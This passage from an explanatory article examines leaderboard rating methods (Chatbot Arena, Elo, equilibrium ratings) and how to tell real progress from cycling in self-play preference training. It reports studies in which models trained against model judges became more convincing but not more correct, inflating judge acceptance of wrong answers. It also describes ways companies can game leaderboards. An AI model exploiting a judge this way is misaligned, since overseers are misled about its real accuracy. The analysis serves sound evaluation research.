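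Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them, but each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

Another concern was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 30 percent. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge, so the result does not show how much the trained model would gain with human voters.

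The team also found that Arena had largely stopped showing 205 models to users, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort a Bradley-Terry fit if old and new models are rarely compared with each other and the mix of prompts changes over time.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025, and Arena released its ranking code in February 2026. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested. Arena also weights the comparisons to correct for showing some models more often than others.

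Companies can still test several private versions, and the policy sets no fixed limit. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversation data with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

### What an equilibrium rating would fix

An equilibrium rating would stop anyone from raising a model's rank by submitting the same favourable prompt many times. It would also stop a company from changing other models' ratings by entering exact copies of its own models, although near-copies could still have some effect.

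An equilibrium rating would not correct for selective reporting. If a company publishes the luckiest of several equally good versions, luck has inflated that version's win rates and will inflate any rating calculated from them. Nor would it correct for biased voters. If voters prefer padded answers, the equilibrium will favour models that pad.

Arena deals with some biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two further biases in votes from a new type of comparison that begins mid-conversation. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and Arena corrected for both. An equilibrium rating could use the corrected results, but switching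 to one would not by itself reveal or remove the biases.

Equilibrium ratings might also create a new way to cheat. They give extra weight to prompts that separate strong models, so a company could look for one unusual prompt that only its own model answers well, instead of submitting hundreds of copies of an ordinary one. Liu, Gemp and colleagues reduce this risk by selecting an equilibrium that does not depend on a single prompt, but they did not test it against such an attack.

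The biggest practical obstacle is missing data. Both three-player methods need results for every pair of models on every prompt, while an Arena user normally compares only two models on each prompt. That is why *Deviation Ratings* uses LiveBench instead of Arena, and why Liu, Gemp and colleagues used a model judge. Arena could group its prompts into categories and calculate each pair's win rate within each category, but the ratings would then depend on how it chose the categories.

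### The case for keeping Elo

Elo can't represent cycles, but this matters little if whole models rarely form them. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging over prompts and answer order. When Lanctot and colleagues ranked 25 models on AgentBench by repeated maximal lotteries, each of the first six rounds had a single winner that beat all the remaining models. Cycles may be more common among models of nearly equal strength, but those models also differ little in practice.

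Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings are also easy to interpret. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 percent, whereas a regret of −0.1 can only be interpreted relative to the equilibrium that produced it. Their sampling errors are well understood too. Arena uses each model's confidence interval to give it a range of possible ranks. A model with two other models' intervals entirely above its own and four overlapping it ranks somewhere between third and seventh. These ranges cover only sampling error, so a leaderboard with millions of votes can have narrow ranges and still be biased.

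Arena was still fitting a Bradley-Terry model in 2026. The equilibrium ratings of Liu, Gemp and colleagues and of *Deviation Ratings* come from one-off analyses of existing benchmarks, and it is unclear whether any smaller public leaderboard uses such a rating. Equilibrium ratings may be more useful as a check on Elo than as a replacement for it. If a model ranks much lower under Elo than under an equilibrium rating, the leaderboard's operator can look for a group of repeated prompts that explains the difference, and then decide whether those prompts reflect what users want.

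## When does beating an earlier version count as progress?

A win over an earlier version counts as progress if the new version also does well against the other versions and its answers are better by some standard other than the training judge's. Showing that each version beats the one just before it doesn't establish either condition. Papers on preference training usually test a model against a fixed opponent and seldom compare all of its saved versions with one another.

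### Adding up the wins

Suppose the judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each 80 percent of the time. Training takes a model from always answering A to always answering B, then C, then A again. An 80 percent win rate means odds of four to one, or a lead of 241 Elo points. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor and adds up the gains will report a gain of 722 points after three rounds. That total implies that the third version should win 98.5 percent of comparisons with the original, but it wins only 50 percent because both always answer A.

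Real training moves more gradually, but the same thing can happen. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) comes with a guarantee that each exact update wins at least half the time against its predecessor. Rosset and colleagues derive it from the quantity that each round maximises. With $\beta$ for the strength of the update, as before, this is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

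The current policy $\pi_t$ scores exactly one half, because it ties with itself and its distance from itself is zero. The new policy has the highest score of all, so it scores at least one half too, and therefore

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The last term measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of direction. A policy that moves in a circle keeps moving, so according to the formula it wins in every round.

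The earlier run with $\beta = 2$, which starts at 60 percent A, shows this.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the previous version | 53% | 55% | 56% | 55% | 54% | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Win rate against the original | 53% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 61% | 57% | 49% | 41% |

The eight versions' wins over their predecessors add up to about 330 Elo points, which would mean the eighth version beats the original 87 percent of the time, but it does so only 41 percent of the time. The wins over the previous version are largest in the last two rounds, when the model starts losing to the original.

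If the judge ranks the answers consistently, each round shifts probability towards higher-ranked answers, and the newest version beats all the earlier ones. But the guarantee also holds when the rankings are inconsistent, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* adds that the guarantee does not mean benchmark scores will rise, and that it does not carry over to the practical version of DNO.

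### A score that has to rise

Hamm and Zhang give an example, involving accuracy, clarity and brevity, in which keeping every winning rewrite can loop forever. They propose an alternative rule, TAME, which scores each version of a prompt on several categories of task. To be kept, a rewrite must raise the average score by at least a chosen margin, and no category may fall more than a chosen tolerance below an anchor. The anchor can be the category's score in the current version, its score at the start, or the best score it has reached.

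The condition on the average prevents cycling, because if the average rises with every accepted change, the system cannot return to an earlier state. A, B and C all average 0.6, so TAME would accept none of the three moves. The margin is needed because scores are estimates. If each decision uses new test questions, two versions of nearly equal quality could keep replacing each other by luck. Hamm and Zhang prove that if the margin exceeds the estimation error, every accepted change is, with high probability, a real gain in the average.

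The proof requires a margin so large that few rewrites pass without a lot of data. In simulations with six categories and 100 questions in each, the margin was 19 percentage points, and only one rewrite passed in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 questions per category and moderate conflict between categories, the rule that used the starting scores as its anchor achieved 86 percent of the gain possible with exact scores. Across all the simulations with margins this strict, none of the 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average, and no run returned to a state it had left.

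Hamm and Zhang also had Qwen3-4B rewrite a prompt for six kinds of task, such as long sums and simple geometry, with programs checking the answers. Here they used much smaller margins than the proof requires. In runs that started from a strong prompt and used no margin, 54 of 120 accepted rewrites brought no gain, and the average fell noticeably at some point in 7 of 10 runs. A margin of one standard error prevented such falls in all 10 runs and kept almost all of the overall gain.

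The choice of anchor matters because small losses can add up over a chain of wins. A rule that checks each category only against the current version limits the loss in one step but not the total. In the strict simulations, one category lost 50 points this way. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, 13 of 30 runs without any check on categories at some point used a prompt that put one category more than 20 points below its starting level. None of the 30 runs anchored to the starting or best scores did. The final prompts showed no such loss in any run, so comparing only the first and last versions would have missed all 13. The anchors slowed improvement: the average score rose by 44 points with the simplest rule, 37 with the starting scores as the anchor and 34 with the best scores.

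None of these experiments used a judge with cyclic preferences. They mainly test TAME's other protections, so the claim that pairwise rules can loop forever rests on the worked example.

How much a rising score shows also depends on how accurate the scores are. If each category's score can be wrong by up to a known amount, the limit on how far a category can fall loosens by twice that amount. If the scores come from a model judge with unknown bias, the limit no longer holds. In the example of the padded answer, the judge's score rises each time the answer doubles in length, so TAME would accept every step and the system would get steadily worse without cycling.

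Even when the score is accurate, always answering A scores the same as the even mix of A, B and C, which nothing beats, so a rule that requires a higher score would never allow a move from A to the mix. TAME prevents cycles by ignoring every preference that the score does not explain. That is reasonable if the score captures what users need, but it gives up an equilibrium's protection against unfavourable comparisons.

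### Comparing every version with every other

Researchers who evolve competing robots and simulated creatures faced this problem long before it arose with language models. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against much earlier ones, and global progress against ones they have not faced before. If each version beats the one before it, that shows only local progress. A cross-play table, which gives the win rate of every saved version against every other, tests for historical progress.

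Here is a table for a model after three rounds of training. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons that the version on the left wins against the version at the top.

| | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 50 | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| **Version 1** | 70 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| **Version 2** | 75 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| **Version 3** | 40 | 45 | 65 | 50 |

Versions 1, 2 and 3 beat their immediate predecessors 70, 70 and 65 percent of the time. Adding up the Elo gaps puts version 3 about 402 points above the original, but version 3 loses to both the original and version 1. If we rate each version by its average log-odds against all four, versions 1, 2 and 3 are 76, 125 and 67 points above the original. By this judge's standard, the first two rounds brought real gains, and the third lost almost half of them by specialising in beating version 2. Nash averaging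 instead ties the three trained versions, because they beat one another in a cycle, and puts the original 42 points below them.

The cyclic part makes up 68 percent of this table, measured by squared log-odds. Calculating it requires no further comparisons, but noise can inflate it, and it was large for the answers X, Y and Z even though they formed no cycle. The win rates here do contain a cycle, in which version 2 beats the original, version 3 beats version 2, and the original beats version 3.

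A quicker check is the newest version's worst result against any predecessor, the measure that AlphaStar's developers used. It needs only the newest row of the table. The worst result is 70 percent for version 2 and 40 percent for version 3, which shows the problem. However, the lowest of many noisy results looks bad by chance. If a model is evenly matched with 20 predecessors and plays each one 200 times, its worst result will on average be about 43 percent. A developer should repeat the worst comparison on new prompts before concluding that the model has forgotten something.

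*ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents by self-play in simulated badminton, includes a table of this kind. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but the ordering is not perfect. Each entry comes from 200 rallies, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points near an even result. With 200 comparisons, version 3's 45 percent against version 1 in the example above would be indistinguishable from a tie.

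A full table comparing $n$ versions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For ten versions and 800 prompts, with every pair judged in both orders, that means 72,000 verdicts but only 8,000 answers, since each version answers each prompt once. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, compared only the champions of every tenth generation in a run of 500, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. They argue that long-term trends survive this thinning, but it may hide a short cycle. If a policy's behavior repeats every ten rounds, every tenth version will look nearly the same.

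Even a perfect table is weak evidence of how a model will perform against opponents from outside the run. Miconi and Channon describe an earlier experiment with predators and prey in which some individuals had trained against all past champions and others only against the latest. Those trained against all past champions were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to the others. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend contests between individuals from separate runs. For a language model, this would require training it again from a different random start and comparing the two sets of versions.

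### Opponents and judges from outside the run

A more demanding test is to freeze the final model and train an opponent to beat it. This can find a strategy that no saved version uses, such as the missing member of a cycle. If the trained opponent wins 60 percent of the time, the final model's exploitability is at least 10 percentage points. If the opponent wins only 51 percent of the time, the final model may be hard to beat or the opponent may have trained badly, so the test gives only a lower limit on exploitability. Training the opponent can take as much compute as the original training. Like a league's exploiters, the opponent may win by exploiting the judge's flaws, so someone has to examine its answers.

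Detecting exploitation also requires a judge that took no part in training. This takes only a new set of verdicts, but the new judge may have the same faults as the one used in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with each model judging its own answers, and tracked their true accuracy separately. The models had to answer without showing their reasoning, which kept accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

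Judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training. A Gemma judge accepted 76 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 92 percent afterwards, and a Llama judge went from 48 to 57 percent. Even a panel of three judges from different families, all of which had to agree, went from 44 to 55 percent. From Zhou's figures, the Gemma judge's overall acceptance rate would have risen from about 81 to 93 percent, so a developer who used it as the independent check would have reported clear progress.

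A judge told only to work the problem out again accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers, but this fell to 1 percent when it had to commit to its own solution before comparing it with the model's. Training on correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised accuracy by 3 points without inflating the judge's acceptance rate. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest where a model usually fails. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 84 percent accuracy and the gap after training was 9 points.

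Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. Ranking models by accuracy on a fixed set of questions also can't produce cycles, because each model's score is a single number. But these tasks don't measure tone, helpfulness or performance on the many requests that have no right answer.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* to measure how far a model can improve by training on its own verdicts. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is who. Gemma 3 4B wrote solutions, judged each one several times, and trained on pairs in which it was confident that one solution was right and the other wrong. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

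Accuracy rose from 31.0 percent to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent over three rounds. The first gain is large and real. The last is doubtful, because 44.1 percent was the best result from four settings for how confident the judge had to be. The other three gave 40.4 to 42.6 percent, all below the second round. With correct labels in the final round, accuracy reached about 53 percent, so the model could still improve, but training on its own judgments no longer helped much.

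A 12-billion-parameter model was an exception, reaching 52.8 percent by criticising and revising its solutions, compared with 53.6 percent with correct labels. But when Qi and colleagues trained the smaller model on more varied questions, most of which had no automatic check, it gained at most about 3 points on other benchmarks. They also found that training raised the chance that a single attempt was right but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was, so the model had mostly become more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

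### Which tests do published results pass?

Papers on preference training usually report win rates against a fixed opponent, and many use a different judge from the one used in training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* does this more carefully than most. It trains with a Skywork reward model, tests with two GPT-4 models as judges, and averages over three training runs. Its method beat INPO on AlpacaEval with both judges, but the margin was 4.6 points with one and 2.1 with the other.

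The judge used in training can also determine which version is kept. In each round of S-SPPO, Chen, Zhu and colleagues keep the version with the highest win rate according to PairRM, which also guides training. They use prompts held out from training, which guards against memorising but not against PairRM's biases. Choosing on the basis of too few questions can also exaggerate the gain. In one of Hamm and Zhang's experiments, choosing among prompts by their scores on only 10 questions per category exaggerated the gain by 5 to 7 points, compared with about 1 point when they used 40 questions.

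Self-play on games with fixed rules has no biased judge, but recent results show that it still needs the other tests. *GameSmith* (2026) trains language models on automatically created games. On new variants, its model won 42.5 percent of series against a fixed opponent, compared with 33.5 percent for a model trained on three existing games, and it won 62.7 percent of series against that model. But the paper reports that the same model was already ahead before self-play began. Without that earlier comparison, readers would have credited self-play with an advantage that came from the starting point.

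In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model trained against a frozen copy of itself in a game between a seeker and a hider. Against outside opponents, it won about 27 points per match against a simple program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, roughly broke even with a more sophisticated program, and lost about 11 points per match to GPT-5.4. Against itself, it scored +5.5 points as seeker and −5.5 as hider. These two scores must cancel out however well it plays, so they don't measure its overall strength. It also did not improve steadily across its saved versions.

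In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a new program becomes champion only if it wins at least 60 percent of the time and the improvement is statistically significant. This rule excludes lucky wins, but it does not exclude cycles if the reigning champion is the only opponent, because every step in the cycle of 80 percent wins would pass. The system keeps all its past champions and, in games with more than two players, uses them as opponents to guard against cycling.

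Papers on preference training rarely report a full cross-play table, the worst result against a past version, or a test against an opponent trained to beat the final model. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* comes closest, with its comparisons between newer and older versions. A run of three rounds gives four models, counting the original, and so only six pairs to compare. Researchers who test every round on a benchmark already have the model answers needed for these comparisons. The table could reveal a fast cycle or a sudden loss like that of version 3, but a slow cycle would need a longer run to show up.
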